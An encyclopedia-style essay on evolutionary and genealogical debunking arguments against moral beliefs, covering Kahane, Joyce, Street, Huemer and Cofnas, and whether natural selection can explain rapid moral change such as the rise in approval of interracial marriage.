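# Evolutionary and genealogical debunking of historically changing moral beliefs

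## What is a debunking argument?

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it. The explanation may cite natural selection, the interests of a ruling class, a person's upbringing or a need for comfort. The debunker concludes that people are not justified in holding the belief if whatever produced it had no tendency to produce true beliefs.

Debunking arguments go back at least to Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, who observed that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He was suggesting that the Greeks had likewise modelled their gods on themselves. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, thinks the latest evolutionary arguments about morality add little to this one. In the nineteenth century Nietzsche traced Christian morality to the resentment of the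 weak towards the strong. Philosophers now use such arguments well outside ethics. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, lists colour, free will, mathematics, religion and time among the topics.

Moral beliefs that have changed over history are an awkward case for debunking arguments. Aristotle thought there was a just way of acquiring slaves, which he called "a species of hunting or war". Slavery is now illegal in every country, as Huemer (2016) notes in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, and anyone who wrote Aristotle's sentence today would seem deranged. A debunker can explain Aristotle's view by the slave-owning society he lived in, but someone else can explain the modern view by modern society. Whether these explanations undermine Aristotle's belief, the modern one, or the idea that people learned something in between depends on how the debunking argument works.

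### The schema and the pill

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave the argument the form that most later writers start from. For a person S and a claim p, it runs:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs that does not tend to lead to the truth about their subject. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is a simple example, but most off-track processes are far from random. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

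The best-known illustration comes from a passage in the philosopher Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose one pill makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost. You have long believed that he lost, and you now discover that somebody once slipped you the "lost" pill. The causal premise holds because the pill explains your belief, and the epistemic premise holds because the pill would have given you that belief whatever happened at Waterloo. You should therefore stop relying on the belief until you have looked the matter up.

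The discovery removes your support for the belief without replacing it, but Joyce says it "doesn't show that your belief is false". The belief is true, since Napoleon did lose.

The causal premise requires an off-track process to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no role for any process that does track the truth. An off-track influence somewhere in the belief's history is not enough, because every belief has one. Suppose you swallowed the pill at the age of ten and read the dispatches from Waterloo at twenty. The pill explains why you first held the belief, but you hold it now because of the dispatches, so the argument fails unless the pill also made you find them convincing. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a similar point about ethics. If people's recognition of good moral reasons helped to produce some of their moral beliefs, then an explanation of those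 beliefs that cites only genes and social pressures is incomplete, much as it would be for a competent mathematician's beliefs about mathematics.

An evolutionary explanation of a belief does not by itself debunk it. Sinclair contrasts morality with beliefs about boulders. Natural selection plausibly gave our ancestors the capacity to form beliefs about boulders partly because those beliefs matched where the boulders were. On Joyce's account, it gave them the capacity for moral judgement because moral judgement made them cooperate, and the truth of the judgements played no part.

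Even so, natural selection would at most explain a capacity for moral judgement, or some broad tendencies in it, and not each individual judgement. Joyce therefore imagines a second pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon but leaves their surroundings to determine, at random, which beliefs they form. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, argues that this version works by attacking a hidden assumption that Napoleon existed, since a person who got the idea of Napoleon from a pill has no ground for thinking there was such a man. The second pill is the closer analogy for moral beliefs that changed. Defenders and opponents of slavery both used the idea of justice, so if natural selection supplied that idea by an off-track route, this counts against both sides. Natural selection does not explain why they disagreed. To explain that, the debunker needs a historical account, and has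 to show that the historical causes were off track as well. Sinclair observes that debunkers usually just assume they were.

### Why this need not be the genetic fallacy

The standard first objection is that a belief's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934 for mistakes such as judging a belief's truth by its origin. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context in which a theory is discovered from the context in which it is justified. By Srinivasan's account, he seems to have been prompted by events in Germany, where he had lost his post in Berlin and the Nazis were condemning theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

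So the fallacy is real, and it can do harm. Kahane's milder example is a conjecture that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to an agonising skin disease that made him loathe himself. Dismissing the views on that ground would be absurd, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons.

Debunkers escape the charge if they conclude only that a belief is unjustified. Joyce distinguishes "truth debunking", which is meant to show that moral judgements are false, from "justification debunking", which is meant to show only that they lack support. The charge does apply to arguments that infer falsehood directly from origin, and Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, note that some evolutionary arguments against religion do conclude that it is false. Arguments about justification avoid the charge because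 how someone came by a belief is plainly relevant to whether they have good grounds for it. Joyce (2013), in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, describes the most promising version as a modest attempt to shift the burden of proof onto those who think their moral beliefs are justified.

Origins matter more in ethics than in Marx's case because Marx had arguments that a critic could inspect, while in ethics, Kahane points out, reasons run out fairly soon. It is hard to say what further principle supports the belief that pain is bad in itself; it simply seems so. When a belief rests only on its seeming true, and an off-track process explains why it seems true, there may be nothing left to justify it.

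### Some moral beliefs or all of them

A local debunking argument (Kahane calls it "targeted") challenges particular beliefs. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, for example, suggests that people may think as they do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. A global argument covers every moral belief. Joyce offers one, and Sharon Street offers another in the form of a dilemma for anyone who thinks that values hold independently of our attitudes. Philosophers still debate the global version. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) rejects the case for distrusting moral intuitions in Joyce's recent book.

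People who use local debunking arguments usually want to discard some moral beliefs and keep others, but Kahane doubts that they can prevent these arguments from also undermining the beliefs they want to keep. For example, Nietzsche would have counted Singer's own utilitarianism as a leftover of Christianity. Kahane also calls Nietzsche's and Singer's historical explanations "at best sketchy speculations". A debunker has to show that an off-track origin is significantly more likely than the alternative, but doesn't have to prove every detail.

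### What "slavery is wrong" might mean

A process can lead people away from moral truth only if there is moral truth, and philosophers disagree about what that would be. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) divides moral realism into four claims: we should take moral language literally, moral claims express beliefs, some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on minds or language. Rival positions reject one or more of these claims.

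Realists hold that "slavery is wrong" is true and would stay true even if everybody approved of slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of independence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think. For realists, the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's being made of carbon. Naturalist realists think wrongness is part of the natural world, perhaps a matter of the misery that slavery causes, so it can have effects and people can investigate it. Non-naturalist realists think it is a further kind of fact that causes nothing. Huemer holds that people grasp some such facts by reflection, as they grasp mathematical truths.

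Constructivists agree that the sentence is true, but they think its truth depends on what follows from what people already value. That makes it more like the diamond's price, although a constructivist can say that most people are mistaken about what their own values imply.

Expressivists deny that the sentence describes a fact. On A. J. Ayer's early version, saying it is like saying "Slavery!" in a tone of disapproval. Later expressivists have tried to show that we can still call such judgements true and justified.

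Error theorists think "Slavery is wrong" is meant to state a fact but is untrue because nothing has the property of being wrong, just as an atheist thinks "God loves you" is untrue because there is no God. They reject constructivist moral facts as well as realist ones. They can still oppose slavery, and Joyce has proposed keeping moral talk as a useful fiction.

"Antirealism" is a loose name for the alternatives to realism, and writers define it differently. Huemer counts anyone who denies that we know any objective moral truths as an antirealist. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats knowledge as a separate question, so someone could believe in objective moral facts and still think nobody has ever been justified in a belief about them. The difference matters because a justification debunker challenges the claim to moral knowledge without challenging the existence of moral facts.

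Kahane thinks that debunking arguments only have force against people who believe in attitude-independent values, since on other views there are no independent values for our attitudes to have missed. Sinclair disagrees. He argues that the debunker need only assume that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified, which sophisticated expressivists accept.

### The earlier belief, the later belief and the step

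If a society once thought slavery acceptable and now thinks it wrong, a debunker can target the earlier belief, the later belief, or the process that led people from one to the other. Debunkers who target that process dispute the claim that the change was a discovery.

Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative": undermining a belief can make its denial look better by comparison, but does not itself support the denial. If the profits of slave-owners fully explain why people once accepted slavery, that acceptance loses its support, but it does not follow that people who condemn slavery are justified. Likewise, if people came to condemn slavery only because condemnation had become respectable, that would undermine their condemnation without supporting Aristotle's defense of slavery. Both explanations could be correct, in which case neither belief is justified on the grounds people actually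 had for it.

The pill also helps show how a debunking argument could target the step from one belief to another, separately from the beliefs themselves. Imagine a village where everyone believes, from false newspaper reports, that Napoleon won at Waterloo. Someone tips the "lost" pill into the well, and everyone changes their mind. Nobody can cite this change of mind as evidence that he lost. Yet he did lose, and a villager who later reads the dispatches will be justified in thinking so, even though the pill first changed her mind. The step can also be sound when the beliefs at either end of it are not. A man who has taken the "won" pill and infers that Napoleon must have kept his throne is reasoning sensibly from an unjustified belief.

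Huemer argued that the long spread of belief in equality, dignity and the wrongness of gratuitous violence is best explained by people coming to see that these values are correct. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) instead explains the trend by self-interest and empathy, neither of which, he argues, tracks moral truth. He says this would not disprove moral realism but would remove one argument for it. To show that the liberal beliefs themselves lack support, a debunker would also have to rule out other grounds that people may have for them.

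### Three complaints in the word "arbitrary"

People who find such histories unsettling often say that they make moral change arbitrary. They may mean that the other view could easily have prevailed, for example if one vote had been lost or one person had died early. They may mean that nobody changed their mind by weighing reasons for or against the view. Or they may mean that whatever caused the change had no tendency to lead people to the truth, which Srinivasan calls "alethic indifference". Only the third claim appears in Kahane's epistemic premise.

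A belief can be open to one of these complaints but not the others. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics, or come to believe the theory of relativity, if he had been a better musician. His belief depended on an accident, but he held it for good reasons and reached it by methods that tend towards truth, so it was arbitrary only in the first sense. When you see a boulder in the road, you believe it is there before you have weighed any reasons, yet your belief is neither a fluke nor unreliable. The doting mother's good opinion of her son is not accidental, but it is faulty because she would have held it whatever he did.

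Srinivasan also uses the case of William Paley to show why accident worries people more in ethics than in science. Paley, who argued that living things show the work of a designer, died four years before Darwin was born. People who know better than Paley are lucky to have been born later, but this troubles nobody, because Darwin's evidence would presumably have persuaded him. Srinivasan is much less confident that argument alone would persuade a sincere Catholic theologian of her view of homosexuality. She still takes herself to know that her own history has been lucky for her feminist commitments, but she doubts that anyone can show such a thing without relying on the beliefs in dispute.

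Abolition could easily have failed, but the abolitionists might still have known that slavery was wrong. A debunker who denies that they knew this has to show that what moved them had no tendency to lead to the truth, and the fact that history could have gone differently does not show that.

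## Why would evolution cast doubt on moral beliefs?

Parents nearly everywhere believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A biologist can explain this belief without asking whether it is true, because ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants. The best-known evolutionary debunking argument starts from explanations like this. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that realists must say how natural selection's influence on our values is related to the moral truth, and that neither answer open to them is acceptable. She targets realism about all values, but many of her critics discuss only morality.

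### What natural selection shaped

Street begins with how much an animal's values affect its survival. A creature that treated danger as a reason to go ahead would walk off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young, so neither would leave many descendants. She argues that evolution should therefore have favoured creatures inclined to value their own survival, help their families, return favours and punish those who harm them on purpose. People in very different cultures do make such judgements. She then imagines a species whose members think that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it and that altruists deserve punishment. If such judgements were common among humans, they would be strong evidence against her premise.

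Natural selection cannot have produced these judgements directly, because it works only on genetically inherited traits. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends more on upbringing than on genes. Street therefore distinguishes full evaluative judgements from basic evaluative tendencies. A basic tendency is an unreflective, wordless pull towards a certain response. A bird may feel pulled to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee seems to feel pulled to help a partner that has groomed it. A full judgement requires language, and the person who makes it can step back and question it. On Street's account, selection shaped the tendencies long before anyone could make full judgements, and the tendencies now influence the judgements people make.

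Evolution's influence on moral beliefs is loose. Street accepts that social, cultural and historical forces also shape what people value, that reflection has a large effect, and that people can disown a tendency they notice in themselves. She claims only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways. So her premise still holds when a society turns against slavery without any change in its members' inherited tendencies.

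Darwin made a similar point in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. In one of Street's own examples, if we had evolved as lions did, men would often feel that killing another man's offspring was called for, and the mother would not hold it against the killer.

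These cases show that our moral beliefs are contingent, which is no objection by itself. But Darwin's murderous sisters would have acquired their conviction much as we acquired ours, through inherited tendencies that suited their way of life, and they would feel just as sure of it. The philosopher Michael Ruse used this contingency to argue against moral realism. Hopster (2018) explains in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that some commentators take Ruse's point to be that our moral beliefs are not "safe", meaning that we could easily have reached false ones by similar means. How easily is partly an empirical question, and nobody can rerun evolution to find out. A realist could also reply that different ways of life bring different duties, so the sisters' moral beliefs and ours might both be right.

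### The dilemma

Suppose selection did shape our values in this indirect way. Street asks realists whether that influence had anything to do with the independent moral truths they believe in.

If the realist says that natural selection did not track moral truth, then it pushed our ancestors towards whatever helped them reproduce, and any match between our moral beliefs and the truth is luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but there is no reason to expect it to. Shafer-Landau (2012) defends realism but illustrates the same worry in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. A man tells you that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, and you learn that he simply assumed the number was the same as the American trade deficit. You can dismiss his figure without knowing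 the right one. A realist who denies that selection tracked moral truth has to accept either that most of our moral judgements are probably wrong or that an astonishing coincidence has made them right.

If the realist says there is a connection, Street thinks the only possible one is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. She calls this the tracking account. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. But the tracking account is a claim about how we evolved, so it has to compete with other scientific explanations. Street thinks the adaptive link account is a better explanation. On that account, evaluative tendencies spread because they prompted useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface.

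One example is the belief that parents owe their own children special care. On both accounts, people inclined to believe this left more descendants. On the tracking account, they did so because parents really do have a special obligation and noticing it helped them reproduce. On the adaptive link account, people who felt obligated looked after their children, and more of the children lived. That explanation is complete whether or not anyone has such an obligation. The tracking account adds the obligation, and its defenders still have to explain how noticing it helped when the care alone kept the children alive.

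The tracking account also has trouble explaining moral beliefs that people have come to reject. Street points to a deep human tendency to treat outsiders as mattering less than members of one's own group. The adaptive link account explains this easily, since people who favoured their own group helped relatives and others who were likely to return the help. A defender of tracking cannot plausibly say that we evolved the tendency because outsiders really do matter less. The defender might instead say that truth explains the later, corrected belief, but Street replies that people can reject one inherited inclination because of other values they hold.

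Artiga (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. Naturalist realists can also say that if wrongness is partly a matter of suffering, our ancestors could have gained from noticing wrongness, as they gained from noticing fires. Street answers that people must use their moral judgements to work out which natural facts wrongness consists in. The realist must then explain why judgements shaped by selection would pick out the right facts, and Street thinks it even less likely that selection favoured ancestors for identifying those facts correctly. Her answer applies only to naturalists who think wrongness would consist in the same natural facts whatever people valued.

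### Giving up realism or giving up justification

Street finds it far-fetched that we know nothing about morality, and she rejects realism because she thinks it leads to that conclusion. She prefers constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on what people value. On this view, it is no coincidence that moral truths overlap with values that selection helped to shape.

Joyce reaches a bleaker conclusion from a similar history. His argument concerns moral judgement in general, which he thinks has a special authority that he calls "practical clout" (Adams 2007, *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*). A moral judgement presents an action as required of you whatever you want. Someone who thinks theft is forbidden, and not merely unwise, may resist temptation better, whether or not anything really is forbidden. In arithmetic, by contrast, the benefit depends on the belief being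 true. An ancestor who saw three wolves enter a wood and two leave was safer believing that one remained only because one was still there.

Koon presents both arguments as meant to show that our moral beliefs are unjustified if moral realism is true. Street responds by giving up realism. Joyce concludes that the beliefs are unjustified, at least until someone finds other support for them. If practical clout is essential to morality, Joyce cannot adopt Street's solution, because practical clout requires obligations to bind people regardless of what they value, and obligations that depend on people's values cannot do that.

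### Is moral judgement an adaptation?

Joyce's argument requires natural selection to have produced moral judgement itself, but the evidence is much better for simpler traits, such as helping. Street relies on two established theories of why animals help each other. Genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives carry copies of them, and helping others can benefit an animal when they return the favour. But an animal can help without thinking that it ought to. People can even follow a rule and penalise those who break it without regarding the rule as a moral one, as they do in chess. Street's evidence from chimpanzees suggests at most that they feel inclined to return favours. She says that such claims need thorough testing, and she makes her whole argument conditional on her evolutionary "speculations" being roughly right.

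Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, found empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt both Street's and Joyce's evolutionary hypotheses. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, describes a rival explanation proposed by the philosopher Marcus Arvan. On Arvan's account, people think morally by using abilities that evolved at different times for other purposes, such as planning ahead and seeing things from someone else's point of view. He holds that moral norms came from our ancestors' reasoning about their own long-term interests, and that each generation teaches them to the next. McKay reports significant evidence that moral thinking is largely a product of culture, although some researchers disagree. Joyce's and Arvan's accounts would both predict that people everywhere make moral judgements, so that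 fact alone does not favour either one.

Street thinks it would not help realists to claim that our capacity for moral insight is a by-product of evolution rather than an adaptation. Our ability to do astrophysics is also a by-product, but it grew out of simpler abilities to find out about our physical surroundings, which selection favoured because they produced accurate beliefs. A realist would have to name a similar forerunner of moral insight and explain how it arose.

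*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* raises a different doubt, about what selection could explain even if the evolutionary story were true. It borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a classroom admits only children who read at third-grade level, the rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not how any of them learned to. Likewise, selection may explain why the world contains people who value their children without explaining how you came to value yours. Joyce's pill, by contrast, acted on the believer. Street agrees that selection explains patterns across a population and not the attitudes of particular people. But a debunker can answer that each person inherits a tendency to value her children, which acts on her much as a pill would. The history of selection is then evidence about whether that tendency is reliable.

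The empirical doubts do more damage to Joyce's argument than to Street's. Street's argument needs only some inherited tendencies that strongly influence our judgements, and it is hard to deny that concern for one's own children is one of them. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* goes further and treats the particular evolutionary claim as replaceable. Street says something similar at the end of her paper, where she allows that any cause could take the place of natural selection if it influenced our values widely enough and explained them better than moral truths did. Hopster agrees that debunkers should draw on history as well as evolution, but he insists that the empirical details matter, especially for beliefs that changed within a few generations, faster than natural selection could plausibly have changed them. A debunker who says that culture changed people's beliefs about slavery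 independently of the truth needs historical evidence, which facts about parental care do not provide.

### Can reflection break free?

One could reply to Street that people can examine and correct their values. According to McKay, the philosopher William FitzPatrick accepts that evolution supplied the raw materials for moral thought, but holds that people have since learned to reason beyond its influence, as they have in mathematics. For example, FitzPatrick says we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because we see that it is cruel, demeaning and unjust, and so grasp what makes it wrong. Its wrongness is then part of why we believe it is wrong. A realist could say the same about people who came to condemn slavery.

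Shafer-Landau looks for moral beliefs that are unlikely to have helped our ancestors reproduce. His candidates include impartial benevolence, kindness to small animals and concern for distant peoples. Debunkers infer from a belief's usefulness that it has an evolutionary origin, so by their own test these beliefs came from somewhere else, and people can use them to check their other moral beliefs. He grants that such beliefs might descend indirectly from useful dispositions such as sympathy. But he thinks debunkers have to show this case by case, because insisting that there must be some evolutionary story makes their view untestable.

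McKay argues that neither reply has a starting point free of the problem. To condemn a practice because it is cruel, you must already believe that cruelty counts against it. You might defend that belief with a further principle, but the defence has to stop somewhere, and McKay thinks it stops at intuitions that evolution has shaped. Street had made the same objection: in reflection we test some of our values against others, so if selection distorted all of them, it distorted the ones we test with. McKay imagines a scientist whose incompetent assistants give him inaccurate data and then assure him that careful reflection will correct it. The scientist could at least draw on what he knows from elsewhere, but McKay says there is no "elsewhere" in morality, because all moral thinking starts from intuition. Mathematics and science escape the objection because ancestors who counted badly or misjudged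 causes tended to die sooner, so our starting points there are probably sound.

McKay also does not think it would help to find moral intuitions that selection did not shape. Selection is what normally makes an animal's basic faculties accurate, so we have no more reason to trust an intuition that it did not shape. If cultural competition produced the intuition instead, the belief may have spread because it made a society richer, more fertile or better at conquest, whether or not it was true.

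This is a good argument against the claim that moral reflection is independent of evolved intuitions, but reflection may not have to be independent of them to be worth something. Scientists sometimes catch bad data because the readings conflict, and people can set one moral intuition against another, as when sympathy for a slave overcomes the habit of discounting outsiders. But they cannot catch an error this way if it runs through all their intuitions. McKay allows that reflection may put some distance between us and our evolved intuitions, but says that distance is not enough if the intuitions are radically misleading. To show that they are not, a realist has to connect the tendencies that selection favoured with the moral truth, either by defending the tracking account after all or by finding a third factor related to both.

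## Can selection explain beliefs that changed within a few generations?

In 1958, 4 per cent of American adults approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94 per cent, which Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) describes as one of the largest changes of opinion the company has recorded. Natural selection usually needs many generations to change a trait, and 63 years is only about two and a half generations. Anyone who cites evolution to debunk present-day moral beliefs has to explain how it could produce a change this fast, or find another cause.

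### Huemer's trilemma

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer raises this problem for adaptationists, who hold that natural selection favoured people with particular moral values because those values helped them reproduce. He asks them to explain the spread of liberal values (equality, dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence), which he credits to moral insight. Adaptationists can say that these values were always adaptive, never were, or have recently become so.

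Huemer finds it hard to believe that liberal values were always adaptive but evolved only within recorded history. Recorded history covers only a few thousand years, and humans had lived in small societies for hundreds of thousands of years before it.

If liberal values were never adaptive, evolution may explain why most past societies were illiberal, but not why so many people are liberal now. Huemer thinks liberal values are correct, so he welcomes this result as an argument that evolution biased people against them.

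Adaptationists could instead say that modern conditions have made liberal values adaptive. This would explain both the illiberal past and the liberal present, but it requires people with liberal values to have had more surviving children than their opponents, and Huemer sees no reason to believe they did. Laws segregating black Americans lasted until the 1960s. It is implausible that racists suddenly began having fewer children then, or that supporters of democracy have been outbreeding supporters of dictatorship for two hundred years.

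The weakest part of the trilemma is Huemer's claim that liberal values are new. Cofnas argues that within small groups they are very old. According to the anthropology he relies on, no known nomadic foraging society lets one man give orders to another, and all have strict rules for sharing food, especially meat from large animals. Chimpanzees, by contrast, live under a dominant male. Cofnas thinks our ancestors did too, until the other males banded together against him a couple of hundred thousand years ago. Hierarchy returned when people settled down and began to farm. So people in modern societies who demand equal treatment may be acting on a dislike of being dominated that evolved long ago.

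Even so, this ancient equality mostly covered men of the same group. Neighbouring groups were often permanently at war, and in one survey of small-scale societies that Cofnas cites, war caused between 8 and 59 per cent of male deaths. A dislike of being dominated explains why people demand rights for themselves, but not why approval of interracial marriage among white Americans rose from 17 per cent in 1968 to a majority by 1997. If the dislike was there all along, something else has to explain why people could act on it in some centuries and not in others.

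### How fast could genes have changed?

A formula that animal breeders use gives a rough idea of how much selection a genetic explanation would need:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average for those who become parents and the average for the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 10 kilograms more than the average, and heritability is 0.5, the next generation will be about 5 kilograms heavier than the last.

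Surveys record approval of interracial marriage as a yes-or-no answer, so the formula needs an extra assumption. Suppose that people's underlying sympathy with such marriages follows a bell curve, and that they say yes when their sympathy passes a fixed threshold. The average person is then about 1.75 standard deviations below the threshold when 4 per cent say yes, and about 1.55 above it when 94 per cent do. That is a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, or about 1.3 per generation if a generation is 25 years.

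Huemer cites a twin study that estimated the heritability of political orientation at about 0.53. If this is rounded to 0.5, the formula gives a selection differential of 2.6 standard deviations in each generation. For selection to be that strong, only the most approving 1 to 2 per cent of Americans could have become parents, which would have excluded most of the 4 per cent who already approved in 1958. Each couple who had children would have needed between 100 and 200 of them to keep the population from shrinking.

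This calculation is only an illustration. It ignores immigration, it relies on a twin study that measured a mixture of political opinions rather than this one alone, and heritability varies with the population and its circumstances. But better figures would not make the genetic explanation plausible. Even if genes accounted for all the variation in people's sympathies, the explanation would require that fewer than a quarter of Americans became parents.

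Gallup's figures for different age groups support the same conclusion without a model. In 2021, 91 per cent of Americans aged 50 or over approved. All of them were at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64 per cent among adults under 30, 56 per cent among those aged 30 to 49, and 27 per cent among those aged 50 or over. Deaths and immigration may account for part of the rise, but a great many people must have changed their minds as adults, and natural selection cannot change a living person's beliefs.

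Genes may still influence moral beliefs, since a trait can be highly heritable and yet change quickly when circumstances change. Tall parents tend to have tall children, for example, but whole populations have grown taller because they ate better. Evolution could similarly explain recent moral change if people inherited a tendency to respond to their surroundings and then their surroundings changed.

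### Evolved responses to threat and safety

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell suggest that the human tendency to exclude outsiders from moral concern is like the armour of some water fleas. These fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it benefits the flea only where there are predators. Biologists call such traits "adaptively plastic".

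Buchanan and Powell argue that people develop an exclusive morality if they grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, violence, competition for scarce resources, and foreign customs that seem to threaten the group's unity. People also learn about outsiders from one another, so a false rumour can have the same effect as a real enemy. Where such signs are rare, and especially where people gain from dealing with strangers, a more inclusive morality can develop, though safety does not guarantee it. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they expect it to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. They expect it to weaken if harsh conditions return, or if enough people are persuaded that they have.

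Natural selection could have favoured this flexibility because a group that attacks every stranger loses trading partners, allies and people to marry. There is evidence that early humans traded over long distances, and hunter-gatherers commonly marry outside their group and form military alliances. Groups that could adjust to their neighbours would therefore have done better than groups that were always hostile.

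Buchanan and Powell draw their evidence from several fields. The evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes are more common in societies with more infectious disease. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in different societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Players from societies with developed markets tended to make much fairer offers. These results fit the theory, but societies with little disease or large markets also have different schools, laws and religions, any of which might explain the results.

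Huemer considers a similar hypothesis, that the same genes incline people towards illiberal beliefs when they are poor and insecure and towards liberal ones when they are well off. He objects that one could invent such a gene to explain any change. He also doubts that liberal values would help people who are secure have more children, and he points out that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. The genes might instead respond to the wealth of the whole society, but nearly all our ancestors lived in poor societies, so natural selection had no opportunity to prepare people for rich ones.

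Buchanan and Powell's version avoids some of these objections. It requires only that our ancestors had some dangerous neighbours and some useful ones, not that they had known rich societies. Buchanan and Powell also explain what people gained from being less hostile. Aristocrats are still a problem for this version. A medieval lord may have had many armed rivals to fear, but that does not explain why he gave so little weight to the interests of his own peasants.

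Surveys provide more direct evidence about security and values. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, argues that people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about autonomy and self-expression, and less about economic and physical security, than people who grow up feeling insecure about survival. Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, tested a related idea with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. They scored each society from 0 to 1 on its acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Bangladesh scored lowest, at 0.03, and Sweden highest, at 0.80. They also scored each society's "life opportunities", a measure that combines life expectancy, fertility, education, income and income equality.

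Societies with more life opportunities were more accepting. More importantly, in about fifty societies surveyed over at least ten years, acceptance rose more where life opportunities improved more. Moving from the bottom of the life-opportunities scale to the top was associated with a 0.28 rise in acceptance, after adjusting for each society's starting point. Growth in civil and political rights made no detectable difference. The decline of religion was the strongest predictor, and Alexander and colleagues think that better lives changed sexual values mostly by making people less religious.

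Alexander and colleagues also suggest an answer to Huemer's point about aristocrats. Among some 130,000 people in 89 societies, opportunities that people shared with most of their compatriots influenced their values more than advantages that set them apart. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, because people find it easier to support other people's freedom when others support theirs. If they are right, we should not expect a rich man in a poor country to become liberal just because he is rich.

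But the survey evidence gives only limited support to Buchanan and Powell. It concerns sexual freedom, while their theory is about outsiders, and the life-opportunities scale does not measure threat. The evidence also does not show that people have an evolved response specifically to safety, since they might value freedom more when they have more use for it, or education might expose them to better arguments. The American figures are also difficult for the theory to explain, because its mechanism works mainly through what people encounter while growing up, and many Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage in middle age or later.

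Cofnas objects that the theory leaves out one of the largest changes, the improvement in the treatment of women. He says men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous outside group that carried disease. Buchanan and Powell could reply that cultures can redraw the line between insiders and outsiders within a single society, and that disgust can lead people to avoid some of its members. That may fit lepers or a despised caste, but it hardly fits wives and daughters, with whom men lived on close terms. So the theory may explain part of the spread of liberal values, such as declining hostility to foreigners, but not all of it.

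*Evolutionary foundations for a theory of moral progress* accepts that moral thinking is flexible but explains it differently. It also charges Buchanan and Powell with begging the question against exclusive conceptions of morality when they defend their view of moral progress. A debunker could accept the flexibility without accepting the claim of progress. If people include outsiders when they feel safe and exclude them when they feel threatened, their beliefs seem to depend on how dangerous outsiders appear, whether or not outsiders matter morally. A realist could answer that fear distorts people's judgement and that safety lets them recognise what was already true. The evidence about threat fits both interpretations.

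### Selection among cultures

Some values can also displace others without genetic change. A society may conquer its neighbours and impose its values on them, or the neighbours may copy it because it seems to be doing well. This kind of cultural selection can work within a generation.

Cofnas's account of early farming is an example. The average farmer 10,000 years ago was probably worse off than the average forager. But farming fed many more people and left a surplus to support soldiers and officials, so farming societies destroyed or absorbed the foragers they met. Large hierarchical societies then defeated smaller or less organised ones, so hierarchy spread even if most people neither preferred it nor thought it just.

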